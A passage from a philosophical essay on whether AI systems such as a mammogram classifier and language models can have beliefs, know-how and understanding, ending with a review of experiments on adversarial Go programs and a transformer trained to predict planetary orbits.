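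1. Beliefs have contents precise enough to distinguish Dylan from Zimmerman.
2. Tracking relations, the links between a state and the things it responds to, can't distinguish them, because whatever tracks one tracks the other.
3. Conscious thought can, because thinking of someone as Bob Dylan is a different experience from thinking of him as Robert Zimmerman.
4. So an unconscious state has such a content only through the conscious thought it is disposed to produce.

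Kriegel's neighbour believes that 13.78 is greater than 12.34 without consciously thinking about it. She would consciously judge this to be true if she were comparing the prices of two books. A zombie could have almost the same state, with the same effects on its behaviour, but without the disposition to make a conscious judgement. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, consider that difference trivial. On the phenomenal view, the disposition makes the neighbour's state a belief. The zombie's state, on that view, carries information but isn't about anything in the way a belief is, and the same would be true of M.

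Step 4 follows only if tracking and experience are the only things that could make the difference. The way a thinker uses the two ideas might also make it. A fan might keep one mental file on Dylan, containing songs, and another on Zimmerman, containing a boy from Minnesota, and draw different conclusions from each. A zombie could also keep two files. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality have another example that is harder to answer by appealing to use. Whatever tracks a rabbit also tracks an undetached part of a rabbit. An interpreter could perhaps reinterpret all of a thinker's ideas together, so that every inference about rabbits became an equally good inference about rabbit parts. Use alone might not settle whether the thinker had rabbits or rabbit parts in mind.

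But experience probably can't settle the matter either. Many philosophers deny that thinking involves any experience beyond inner speech and mental images. If thoughts about Dylan and Zimmerman feel different only because the names sound different, someone who repeated the names without knowing whose they were would have the same two experiences.

### Kriegel's two Truth Arguments

Kriegel asks what this would mean for truth as an epistemic good, something worth having for its own sake in our thinking. His first argument is:

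1. There can be no beliefs unless there are phenomenally conscious beliefs.
2. There can be no true beliefs unless there are beliefs.
3. Truth can't exist as an epistemic good unless there are true beliefs.
4. So truth can't exist as an epistemic good unless there are phenomenally conscious beliefs.

Premise 2 is a logical truth. Premise 1 depends on the Dylan argument, which Kriegel admits is debatable. Even if that argument succeeds, it shows only that beliefs require a disposition to have conscious beliefs. Raleigh's objection to Smithies then applies too, since the disposition may never produce a conscious belief. Kriegel supports premise 3 by pointing out that a true proposition with nobody to believe it adds nothing of epistemic value. But this leaves out cases in between, such as the inner map that guides an animal home. The map may not be a belief, but the animal uses it, and its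 accuracy may have epistemic value.

The second argument relies on a different contrast between conscious and unconscious beliefs:

1. Only conscious beliefs exist independently of interpretation.
2. Only beliefs can have truth as an epistemic good.
3. So only conscious beliefs have it independently of interpretation.

Tim Crane supports premise 1 by asking how many unconscious beliefs you have. There seems to be no answer, because interpreters could divide up what you unconsciously believe in many equally good ways. But there does seem to be a fact about how many conscious judgements you made over lunch yesterday, even if nobody could discover it.

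Yet the hills in Wales don't depend on interpretation, even though nobody can say exactly how many there are. Conscious judgements may be no easier to count. Thinking that the soup is cold and too salty could be one judgement or two. Jerry Fodor argued that our success in predicting what other people will do would be a miracle if beliefs weren't real, and many of the beliefs we rely on for these predictions are unconscious. Someone could also reject premise 1 by holding that even conscious beliefs depend on interpretation. The second argument also allows that a zombie could have true beliefs relative to an interpretation.

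### Content from learning and selection

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain content without appealing to experience. Any account based on tracking has to explain how a state can be wrong. Suppose a state M is meant to detect cancer, but a harmless cyst can also cause it. If M were about whatever causes it, it would be about cancer-or-cysts and would never be mistaken. Functions solve this problem because a thing can have a function it fails to perform, as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood.

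In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argues that an inner state gets its function from learning. Suppose a bird gets sick after eating striped caterpillars. An inner state that occurs when the bird sees one begins to make it turn away, *because* the state indicates such caterpillars. From then on, the state's function is to indicate them, and it misrepresents when something else triggers it.

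The mammogram system's training was similar. The training algorithm gave M its influence over the score because M correlated with cancer in the labelled images. So M plausibly has the function of indicating cancer, and it misrepresents when it occurs in response to a cyst. But M also correlated with pale, ragged patches and with whatever led people to apply the label "cancer", and Dretske's account doesn't clearly determine which of the three M has the function of indicating. This problem arises in practice. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Céline Budding describes an image classifier that recognised pictures of horses by a watermark found in all the horse pictures in its training set. Training had favoured the classifier's internal state because it agreed with the label "horse", but the state was responding to the watermark.

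Millikan instead looks at what uses a state and asks what had to be true for that use to succeed. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. In the mammogram system, later stages of the network use M to produce a score, and the clinic uses the score to decide whom to recall. If the developer kept this version of the software because its recalls helped find cancers, then M means cancer, since ragged patches that weren't cancer didn't contribute to that success.

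Millikan's account also allows M to mean cancer when most high scores are wrong. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 breasts have cancer, and the software flags 88.7% of breasts with cancer and 12.6% of those without, as it did in the UK study. Of every 1,000 breasts, it would flag about 4 with cancer and 125 without.

Neither account distinguishes Dylan from Zimmerman, since a function of detecting one is a function of detecting the other. But M can be right or wrong about a breast without drawing distinctions this fine. Requiring this precision may therefore be reasonable for human beliefs but too strict for truth in general.

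A supporter of Searle could object that M's function comes from the engineers who chose the labels, so its intentionality is still derived. But the engineers needn't have assigned M a meaning or even known that it existed. Breeders and trainers also shape the dogs that search for explosives, and few people would conclude that a dog's states are about explosives only for its handler. The comparison is imperfect because the dog, unlike the software, has needs of its own.

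These accounts also have strange implications for Donald Davidson's thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of him. Since the copy has no history of learning or selection, its states would at first have no functions and so no content, however rich its experience. But a zombie with an ordinary evolutionary past could think about everything we can.

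### Content from interpretation

Daniel Dennett recommended treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting its behaviour from that. He called this the intentional stance. In his view, if the stance reliably reveals patterns in the system's behaviour that we would otherwise miss, the system has the beliefs we attribute to it, and there is no deeper fact about what it really believes.

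One of Dennett's examples is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters, which enters a certain state when it detects one. Its owners move it to Panama, where a local coin produces the same state. At first this looks like a mistake. Once the machine has the job of accepting the local coins, the state is best interpreted as registering them, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought the contents of our own minds ultimately depend on purposes in a similar way, with natural selection in place of the owners. So he denied that people have a special, original intentionality that machines lack.

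On this view, "the software takes that patch for a tumour" is a fair interpretation of M while the software is working in a clinic. But this interpretation predicts little more than "pale, ragged patches raise the score" does. The software is near the bottom of Dennett's scale, along with the thermostat. An AI agent that looks for trains when the flights are full would be much higher, because describing it by its goals and beliefs predicts what it will do across many situations.

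Searle thought that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs must be false, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. A follower of Dennett can answer that a thermostat is at the bottom of a scale and still differs enormously from a person. The more serious difficulty is that two interpretations might predict a system's behaviour equally well. Dennett accepted that there would then be no fact about which was right, which is hard to believe about one's own thoughts.

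### Tacit knowledge in language models

Budding tries to show, without first settling what gives a state its content, that language models can have a kind of knowledge. She uses Martin Davies's 1990 definition of tacit knowledge, which lies between merely conforming to a rule and storing the rule explicitly. A database that looks up the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has explicit knowledge in this sense. A network that separates cats from dogs might conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, and its correct answers alone don't show which rule, if either, describes how it works.

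Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- Semantic description: people can describe the system's inputs and outputs as meaning something.
- Causal systematicity: when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one common mechanism leads from those inputs to those outputs.
- Syntactic structure: those inputs share a property that engages the mechanism.

Suppose two networks both complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". One has memorised each sentence separately, while the other processes every sentence about the tower through the same component. Their answers are identical, but an engineer could tell them apart by changing one part of each network so that it completed one of the sentences with "Rome". In the first network, only that sentence would change. In the second, every sentence about the tower would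 change, and only this network has tacit knowledge that the tower is in Paris.

Davies denied that standard neural networks could meet the third condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no single property. Budding replies that similar representations are enough if they lead to the same processing, and that language models place words with similar meanings close together. This change seems reasonable, because Davies's condition was meant to ensure common processing.

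Her main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in GPT-J, an early language model, in 2022. They disrupted the model's activity until it gave wrong answers, then restored it piece by piece to find which parts brought the right answer back. When they rewrote a stored association to put the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model's output also described people passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. Their edits usually affected paraphrases of the edited fact and left unrelated facts unchanged.

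Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in a model worked about as well, so the method may not show where the model stores a fact. Experiments on newer models have had mixed results. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer, but replacing "Spanish" with "French" didn't stop it from writing in Spanish. This suggests that more than one mechanism carried the information about the language.

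Searle could accept all these results, because derived intentionality is enough for Davies's first condition. Budding argues that the model's words refer to things "in a conventional sense", and that convention comes from people. So tacit knowledge of this kind is a well-defined version of structural know-how, but it doesn't show that the model itself means anything by "Paris". Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in any stronger sense. Tacit states may not be beliefs, since they usually serve one narrow purpose, as subdoxastic states do.

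The mammogram system could have tacit knowledge too. If a single internal mechanism, M, raises the score for many different-looking cancers, the system tacitly knows something about what cancer looks like. Its success on new cases makes pure memorisation unlikely, but researchers would have to intervene on M to find out whether it is one mechanism or several.

### Whether language models have beliefs

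Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a much stronger conclusion without looking inside the models. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. They then connect answering to other mental states:

- Anything that reliably answers a variety of questions on a topic knows things about it.
- Anything that knows something also believes it.
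- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and anything that performs actions has intentions.

They conclude that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that their defence is neutral on consciousness. If the defence succeeds, then a system could have knowledge and beliefs whether or not it experienced anything.

Cappelen and Dever argue that we find out what students know by asking them questions, so anyone who agrees that Claude correctly answered a question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the capital needs a reason for applying a different rule to machines. They also say that the Chinese Room doesn't threaten their argument, because they treat good answers as evidence of understanding, not as what understanding consists in, and evidence can be strong even when it could mislead. If we find Jones standing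 over a corpse with a knife, for example, the possibility that he is innocent doesn't make him less suspicious.

Searle anticipated something like this. He agreed that it would be rational to attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved just like us if we knew nothing else about it, but he thought we should withdraw the attribution once we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. Learning about the program would be like learning, in the murder case, that Jones is a surgeon called to help. The disagreement is therefore about whether facts about the mechanism count against the behavioural evidence.

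Cappelen and Dever think a system that predicts text could also understand it. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it would be a fallacy to infer that it has no value. They are right, but engineers trained language models to continue text written by people who understood what they were writing about. Such training could produce many of the same sentences with or without understanding, so the sentences are weaker evidence of understanding than they would be from a person.

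Their account of justification is more tentative. They suggest that ChatGPT believes the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar because it is disposed to say so, and that this disposition is also its evidence. They compare this to the way a sentence can strike a fluent speaker as ungrammatical before she can explain why. But her sense of grammar is good evidence partly because speakers' habits help determine what is grammatical, and those habits don't determine whether, for example, a drug is safe. If the disposition to say something were always evidence for it, a model that invented a court case would have evidence that the case existed.

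A chatbot's sentences might be meaningful even if the chatbot meant nothing by them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses cases in which a doctor accidentally says something they don't mean. The doctor's words still have their usual meaning. So someone can accept that chatbots produce meaningful language without accepting that they have beliefs.

Bishop (2020) denies in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* that computation can produce any understanding. He wrote that there had been almost no progress in getting machines to apply knowledge from one domain to another. Language models have since made that a much weaker reason to doubt that machines understand, although Searle's argument does not depend on how well programs perform.

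In the master's thesis *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, Thalmann (2026) makes a more limited denial. He denies that the traditional analysis of knowledge applies straightforwardly to a neural network, since philosophers have usually tied belief and justification to a point of view from which someone can weigh reasons. He also denies that the network has tacit knowing in Michael Polanyi's fuller sense, because it mathematically optimises how it combines information and doesn't mean anything by it. He accepts that it has a "thin, performance-based know-how" within the area of its training, but thinks the competence belongs mainly to the human practice that trains, checks and corrects it.

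### Know-how without belief

In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program written as instructions for a person to carry out on paper. The person needn't know how to play chess, or even that the symbols stand for chess moves. The person, the instructions and the paper together can still produce good moves, which raises the question of whether the whole system knows how to play.

Thalmann's position allows a system without beliefs to have know-how, because his thin know-how requires only performance. Ryle's position does too, if the system detects and corrects its mistakes in new situations. Such a system can also have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, but whether that is know-how depends on whether structural know-how deserves the name.

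Millikan's account allows a system to have states that are about things but are simpler than beliefs. She thought that some signals both describe a situation and direct a response. A bee's dance, for example, shows other bees where the nectar is and sends them to it. M could likewise represent that there is cancer here and prompt a recall, without being a belief that the system could use for anything else. This is the best argument that the mammogram system has know-how with content but without belief. Kriegel's Truth Arguments don't rule it out, because they concern true beliefs and he sets know-how aside.

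Intellectualists can't accept know-how without belief if knowing a fact requires believing it. Cappelen and Dever accept that requirement for factual knowledge, so to separate know-how from belief they would have to treat it as something other than factual knowledge. The separation matters less on Dennett's view, because attributing beliefs to a system with flexible enough know-how will usually be the best way to predict its behaviour. Searle denies that running a program is enough to give a system literal knowledge of either kind. He thinks we say that an automatic door "knows when to open" because we extend our own intentionality to our tools, and he would say the same of software that "knows how" to find a tumour.

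## Understanding and what it adds to competence

Even if the mammogram system knows how to find tumours, it may not understand them. Structural know-how can produce correct answers without any grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. The pigeons, for example, could sort images of breast tissue without understanding anything about cancer.

Philosophers disagree about what a pathologist's understanding adds to the birds' competence. Some think it adds further abilities, which an unconscious machine could in principle have. Others think grasping something is itself an experience, in which case no unconscious machine could do it.

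### Understanding as ability

Alison Hills gave a well-known ability account in *Understanding Why* (2016). Suppose a patch on a mammogram has a ragged edge because a tumour has grown into the tissue around it. On Hills's account, a radiologist who understands why the edge is ragged believes this explanation and can, in the right circumstances:

- follow someone else's explanation of the ragged edge
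- explain it in her own words
- conclude that the edge will probably be ragged when she learns that a tumour has grown into the surrounding tissue
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as a growth that pushes the tissue aside and so has a smooth edge
- give the right reason when she learns that the edge is ragged
- give the right reason in a similar case.

A medical student who has memorised the sentence "it's ragged because the tumour has invaded" may know why the edge is ragged. He doesn't yet understand it, because he couldn't work out what to expect from a growth with a smooth edge.

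Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) argues that scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it using a theory that is intelligible to them, meaning that they have the skills to use it. One sign of this is being able to see roughly what the theory implies without doing exact calculations. According to the kinetic theory, for example, a gas consists of moving molecules. Someone who finds this theory intelligible can see that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. A student who can only put numbers into the formula will get the same answer without seeing why the pressure had to rise.

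In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) examines the understanding that people show in what they do. He objects to treating it as mere ability. People with sharper eyesight see more detail than others, but they don't understand more, just as standing in an archive isn't the same as understanding history. Stuart therefore argues that understanding requires skills, which people learn for a particular task and can to some extent control. In one of his examples, a layman takes in an X-ray more or less passively, whereas an expert who can see tumours in it scans the image, classifies what she sees and makes a judgement.

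John Bengson argued that this kind of understanding is an intellectual grasp of a method, including how each step leads to the next and how much leeway it allows. Stuart replies that mastery often comes before this grasp. He cites Luana Poliseli's four-year study of ecologists, which found that they often developed their skills before anyone had made the method explicit. So a radiologist can understand a scan without being able to state how she reads it.

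Stuart also holds that the person must be responsible for having the skills, and that in science developing them must be praiseworthy. He denies that any current or near-future algorithm has pragmatic understanding, though he thinks people can use AI to increase their own. The credit requirement is hard for the mammogram system to meet, since its engineers did the work. But credit depends on how someone acquired a skill and makes no difference to what they can do with it. If a pill gave someone a radiologist's trained eye overnight, she would have done nothing to earn the skill, but she would read scans as well as a colleague who had studied for years. It seems harsh to say that only the colleague understands the scans.

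### Four marks of understanding

These accounts suggest four marks of understanding that don't depend on credit: explaining why, answering what-if questions, transferring what one knows to new cases, and noticing when a method doesn't apply. Hills's list of abilities covers most of these. The last is not on her list, but it fits Stuart's requirement of control, because deciding sensibly whether to use a method requires some idea of when it works.

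A radiologist who recalls a patient can explain why, by saying that the edge of the patch is ragged and that a tumour may have grown into the tissue around it. The software produces only a mark and a score. Engineers could train it to print an explanation too, but that alone would be weak evidence of understanding, because the software might have learned which sentences go with which pictures, much as it learned which scores do. Testing whether it understands would take follow-up questions, as it would with the student.

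Understanding helps people answer what-if questions. Suppose the patient had an operation on that breast last year. The radiologist would think again, since a surgical scar can also have a ragged edge. Software that receives only the image can't take the operation into account. An engineer could alter some pixels to see how the score depends on the image, but answering the question about the operation requires knowing how the image depends on the breast.

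The software does best at transferring what it has learned to new cases, since it can read mammograms it has never seen, though these are still mammograms. A radiologist who knows how tumours grow can use that knowledge to read an ultrasound scan of the same breast, which looks quite different. Transfer comes in degrees, so on an ability account understanding does too.

**Noticing when a method doesn't apply.** If an image is blurred or the breast is badly positioned, a radiologist asks for another picture. A classifier without added checks scores any image it receives. Engineers can add a check that rejects images unlike those in the training set, which would give the system a small part of this ability. The scar is a harder case, because the image looks normal and the method fails for a reason related to the patient's history.

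None of the four marks is defined in terms of experience. If an unconscious system had all four across a wide range of cases, a defender of the ability view would have to say that it understood mammograms.

### The tomato and the sun

*The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (Bourget 2015) argues that grasping does not consist in such abilities. Its opening example is an achromat, a person with no colour vision, who believes that ripe tomatoes are red. His belief is true, and when he asks for a red shirt, he wants a red one. Yet he seems not to grasp something about the redness of tomatoes. Knut Nordby, himself an achromat, wrote that his thorough theoretical knowledge of colour could not help him understand its true nature.

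Other examples involve no defect of vision. Many people learn at school that the sun's volume is about 1,300,000 times the earth's. They believe it, but they grasp it better when someone compares the earth to an apple seed and the sun to a basketball. Bourget also describes Jane, who had smoked for fifteen years and was fully informed about the dangers. She quit only when a colleague who smoked got lung cancer. Bourget thinks she then grasped the dangers she already knew about.

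Bourget raises four objections to the inferential theory, on which someone grasps a proposition to the extent that their thought of it connects in the right way with their other thoughts and intentions. He counts most existing accounts as inferential, including Stephen Grimm's, on which grasping is an ability to anticipate how parts of a system would behave if other parts were different.

One is that nobody can say which inferences count. Suppose that a person's grasp of a proposition is the share of its consequences that they can infer:

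grasp = *m* / *n*

*m* is the number of consequences the person can infer and *n* is the number there are. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, but a brain can infer only finitely many, so *m*/*n* approaches zero as *n* grows, and nobody grasps anything. If *m* instead counts what a perfectly rational version of the person could infer, everyone fully grasps whatever they can think. This is a good objection to counting consequences, but Hills instead lists abilities connected with one particular explanation. An examiner can set ten well-chosen what-if questions without knowing how many others there are.

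Bourget also argues that inferences are neither sufficient nor necessary for grasping. He can infer from the sun's volume, 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, that the sun is bigger than his house and would make a bad tennis ball. But he doesn't feel that he grasps how big it is, because a number ten times larger wouldn't change what ran through his mind. Similarly, someone with no colour vision who knew enough optics could draw more inferences about colours than most people who see them, without grasping them. And anyone looking at a sheet of paper grasps its shape, even if they can't work out that two identical triangles would make the same shape.

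His third objection is that the inferential theory makes some good explanations circular. We want to say that Jane began to act on her belief because she grasped it. If grasping a belief consists in being disposed to act and reason on it, this means only that she became disposed to act on it because she became disposed to act on it. A defender of the theory can answer that perhaps Jane could previously use the information to answer questions about smoking, but her colleague's illness made it available when she was deciding whether to light a cigarette. That mechanism would explain the change without mentioning experience.

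Bourget says that people's grasp of something can change greatly while their inferences about it hardly change. He uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. In Bourget's version, she can't imagine colours. When she leaves and sees something red, she doesn't become noticeably better at reasoning about colours, but she grasps for the first time what red is like.

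David Lewis thought that Mary gains abilities to recognise, remember and imagine red. She can now pick out the ripe tomatoes by looking, which the achromat can't do, so they differ functionally, even if not in inference. Lewis's proposal doesn't end the dispute, because imagining red is itself an experience. A machine with a colour camera could store and reconstruct shades of red, and Bourget would say it still didn't grasp what red is like.

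That may be true of red, but red is an unusually favourable example for Bourget. We ordinarily know what red is like by seeing it, so of course someone who can't see it misses something. A tumour is malignant because of the way its cells grow and spread, which isn't a visual quality like red. A blind pathologist who had the relevant facts read out to her could presumably understand as well as her colleagues why a tumour is dangerous.

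### Grasping as experience

Bourget proposes that to grasp a proposition at a given moment is to have an experience with that proposition as its content. People still grasp propositions while asleep, which he explains as a disposition to have such experiences. In 2015 he thought that grasping in the moment was all or nothing. He suggested that when someone seems to grasp a proposition only partly, they fully grasp a similar one instead.

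Bourget's *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* revises this and allows for degrees. It calls a part of a proposition a constituent if nobody could experience the proposition without experiencing that part. A thought is "graspy" to the extent that it is made up of experiences of close versions of all the proposition's constituents, or of dispositions to have such experiences. For example, Tara, a twelve-year-old, reads about the sun's volume and then finds a scale drawing. She never experiences the sun itself as part of her thought, or a ratio of exactly 1.3 million. But she now experiences something close to that ratio and can picture it again later, so she grasps the fact better than before.

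Bourget admits that he doesn't know exactly how far our experience reaches. He suggests, as a rough guide, that it extends to what our prehistoric ancestors often needed to think about, such as danger, causes and other people, but not to viruses, electrons or contracts. Presumably it doesn't extend to malignancy either. So, on his theory, a radiologist who thinks "this tumour is malignant" can at best partly grasp that thought, through the look of the patch, a sense of danger and perhaps a mental picture of something spreading. Much of what she knows about cancer that the pigeons don't would then lie outside her grasp. This makes it less plausible that experience is the main thing understanding adds to competence in a field like medicine.

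McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, also thinks that grasping depends on experience, but objects that having the thought and the experience side by side isn't enough. Imagine someone who has learned all about agave plants from books without pictures. She can tell you how two species differ, but she can't see which is which when both are in front of her, and can't picture the difference either. She has the right beliefs and the right visual experiences but hasn't connected them. McSweeney calls the connection fulfilment, a term she takes from Edmund Husserl. It has three parts:

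1. The person perceives, imagines or even hallucinates something.
2. She also thinks about it in the abstract way in which one can think about a tesseract without picturing one.
3. She matches what she experiences with what she is thinking about.

When Mary sees a tomato and thinks "so that's red", she fulfils a belief she already held. Each new way of fulfilling a proposition improves her grasp of it. People almost never grasp a proposition completely, because that would usually require fulfilling it in every possible way.

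The agave example doesn't isolate experience as well as McSweeney needs it to. The reader fails a practical test because she can't tell the plants apart. Someone who rejects the phenomenal view could say that she has failed to connect two sources of information, and that a machine could connect them without experiencing anything.

McSweeney separates understanding *that* something is so from understanding *why*. She grasps very well that she has a migraine coming on but has almost no idea why. She suggests in a note that supporters of the inferential and phenomenal theories may be describing two different phenomena. This seems right, and it matters for medicine. A doctor who has never had a migraine may understand far better than her patient why the patient has one, though the patient has a better grasp of what it is like.

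McSweeney also holds that grasping has no essential connection with truth or justification. Someone whose vaccinated parent died of covid may grasp that death vividly and become more confident in the false belief that vaccines don't prevent deaths. So grasping can give a belief more influence over what someone does without making it more likely to be true. McSweeney accepts that zombies couldn't grasp anything but says they could perhaps still know things.

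### Kriegel's Understanding Argument

Kriegel uses the basketball and the apple seed to argue that a world of zombies would lack something of epistemic value:

1. There is a kind of understanding that isn't reducible to knowledge of facts or to knowledge by acquaintance.
2. This kind of understanding requires consciousness.
3. It is worth having for its own sake.
4. So there is something of epistemic value, separate from both kinds of knowledge, that requires consciousness.

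Knowledge by acquaintance is direct awareness of a thing, as opposed to knowledge of facts about it. Two people might know all the same facts about the taste of mango even if only one has tasted it. Kriegel finds it plausible that the one who has tasted it is better off, and that only a conscious being could be acquainted with anything.

Kriegel supports premise 1 by imagining someone who reads that the sun is to the earth as a basketball is to an apple seed, but doesn't picture the basketball and the seed. She has learned another fact, but she still lacks something she would gain by picturing the two together. Kriegel is less sure that what she lacks is more than acquaintance with the relation between the two sizes. If it isn't, premise 1 fails, though the example would still support the value of acquaintance. He himself leans toward the argument about acquaintance and one of his arguments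 about truth.

The argument is also narrower than its name suggests. Kriegel thinks that understanding why something happened is plausibly just knowing what caused it, and he doesn't claim that this kind of understanding requires consciousness. So a machine that could explain why a patch was ragged wouldn't be a counterexample to his argument, which gives no reason to deny that the machine understood why.

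### From human grasping to all understanding

To show that unconscious machines understand nothing, one has to show that understanding requires feeling, not just that human grasping feels like something. Bourget observes that suddenly grasping an idea feels like something, while acquiring a new inferential ability does not. But an experience can accompany an ability without being part of it. A child may feel a thrill when she first balances on a bicycle, but she could ride just as well without the thrill.

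Functionalists define grasping by what it does. In people, it brings information together so that they can reason with it and act on it. If a machine did the same, functionalists would say that it grasped the information too. Bourget needs to explain why grasping improves reasoning, and in his 2015 paper he appeals to theories that connect consciousness with a global workspace. This creates a difficulty for his position, because a machine with such a workspace could grasp things on his own theory if consciousness is just the workspace. If consciousness is something more, the workspace might explain the better reasoning without it.

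Bourget discusses a related worry in his example of Sue, a student who solves a logical puzzle by talking it through in her head. He agrees that we can imagine the same language processing happening unconsciously, but he says this is irrelevant because he wants to know how people actually do it. In people, he thinks, conscious inner speech is the medium of reasoning. He may be right about people, but a theory of how people understand doesn't by itself show that nothing else could understand in another way.

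Bourget uses "grasping" as a name for whatever the clearest human examples of it have in common at a deeper level. If that is experience, a machine without experience doesn't grasp anything, however well it answers. He compares people who find it natural to say that large language models understand their prompts to people who know no marine biology and find it natural to call whales fish. Whales resemble fish only superficially, and the word "fish" is supposed to group animals by their deeper nature.

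The comparison works only if understanding is like being a fish, which depends on more than what an animal does. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately, and their wings have little in common inside, but they are all wings because of what they do. When patients want a doctor who understands their disease, they mostly want someone who can explain it, foresee what will happen and recognise an exception. Understanding is therefore more like being a wing, because patients care about what it does.

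Experience without any of these abilities also doesn't seem to be enough for understanding. Some of Bourget's critics imagine a beaver that has an experience of a complex proposition but can't reason about it at all. Bourget questions whether our intuitions about such cases are consistent, and says the cases are irrelevant anyway because he wants to explain realistic ones. But if the beaver did grasp the proposition, grasping would be a very small part of what we hope for in an expert.

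Another reply to the phenomenal view is that the feeling of understanding can mislead. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then gave themselves lower ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Bourget answers that by grasping a fact he means experiencing that fact, and that someone can have the general "aha" feeling of understanding without doing so. This is a fair answer, but Bourget also thinks that experiences of thinking are fleeting and that we probably don't notice most of them. If so, people often can't tell by introspection whether they have grasped something, and have to find out by trying to explain it, as Rozenblit and Keil's volunteers did.

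Robert Pepperell defends a closer link between consciousness and performance in *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* (2022). He distinguishes the natural understanding that people have from the artificial understanding of the machine-learning systems of the time. He reserves "machine understanding" for a human-like understanding in a machine, which engineers had yet to build. He argues that natural understanding involves consciousness, and that this partly explains why people did better than machines at some tasks. He therefore recommends that engineers model the natural processes as closely as they can.

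Pepperell's distinction is useful because it allows for more than one kind of understanding. His explanation of human performance also has consequences that researchers can check. If some tasks require consciousness, unconscious machines should keep failing them. But if a machine succeeded, its success wouldn't show whether the machine was conscious or the task didn't require consciousness.

### What tests can settle

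The four marks are abilities, so examiners can test a machine for them much as they test a student. The test needs new cases, follow-up questions that a memorised answer won't fit, and some cases in which the right response is to decline to answer. A system might still pass by an unforeseen shortcut, which is a reason to vary the questions and also look inside the system. Some of what the phenomenal theories describe is testable too. For example, Jane stops smoking, Mary can pick out ripe tomatoes by sight, and the agave reader may learn to tell the species apart.

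Whether a system deserves credit for its skill is a separate question. Its training records can show how it acquired the skill, but philosophers would still have to decide whether that kind of history earns credit, and whether understanding requires it.

No behavioural test could settle whether the system experiences what it grasps. A zombie radiologist, who has no conscious experience, would explain the ragged edge, ask about last year's operation and send back the blurred image, just as her conscious twin would. She understands the scan as well as her twin does on the ability view, but grasps nothing on the phenomenal view. Her perfect test results would not be evidence against the phenomenal view's verdict.

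## Tests of competence and understanding in AI systems

The following experiments test the four marks of understanding: explaining why, answering what-if questions, transferring knowledge to new cases and noticing when a method doesn't apply. They don't measure consciousness, since a zombie would do just as well on them. But a system that gives correct answers and lacks these abilities differs from an expert in more than conscious experience. The results apply to particular models at particular dates, and models have changed so fast that a failure in 2024 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

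### Go programs and the ring of stones

Go is a board game in which players surround and capture each other's stones. By 2022 the best programs played it far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat KataGo, the strongest program then available to the public. They trained a second program by having it play against KataGo and letting it check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. This training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

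The second program lost to amateurs, but it learned to beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which the program then captured. KataGo examines possible continuations before each move. When it examined about 4,000 per move, which the researchers estimate made it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 1,007 of 1,052 games. When it examined ten million, it still lost 72% of the time.

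KataGo did not detect that its usual way of evaluating positions had stopped working. Amateurs do better, at least in the sense that they beat the opponent that beat KataGo. But the comparison is a little unfair, because nobody has trained a program against one human professional who forgets each game. A professional who lost a ring of stones would watch for rings in the next game, while KataGo's network stayed the same between games. Human experts could also learn the opponent's strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

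KataGo remained vulnerable to such attacks even after training against them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring. Someone who understood why the first ring was in danger would probably have recognised the later ones. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what the rings had in common.

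### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

KataGo's weakness showed up as lost games, but a system could also be right in every case anyone tries and still have missed the underlying principle. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999).

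The researchers then tested whether this knowledge would transfer. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers gave the network some further training, known as fine-tuning, so that it would output the force on a planet instead of its next position. If the network had already learned something equivalent to Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its answers for the other points were poor.

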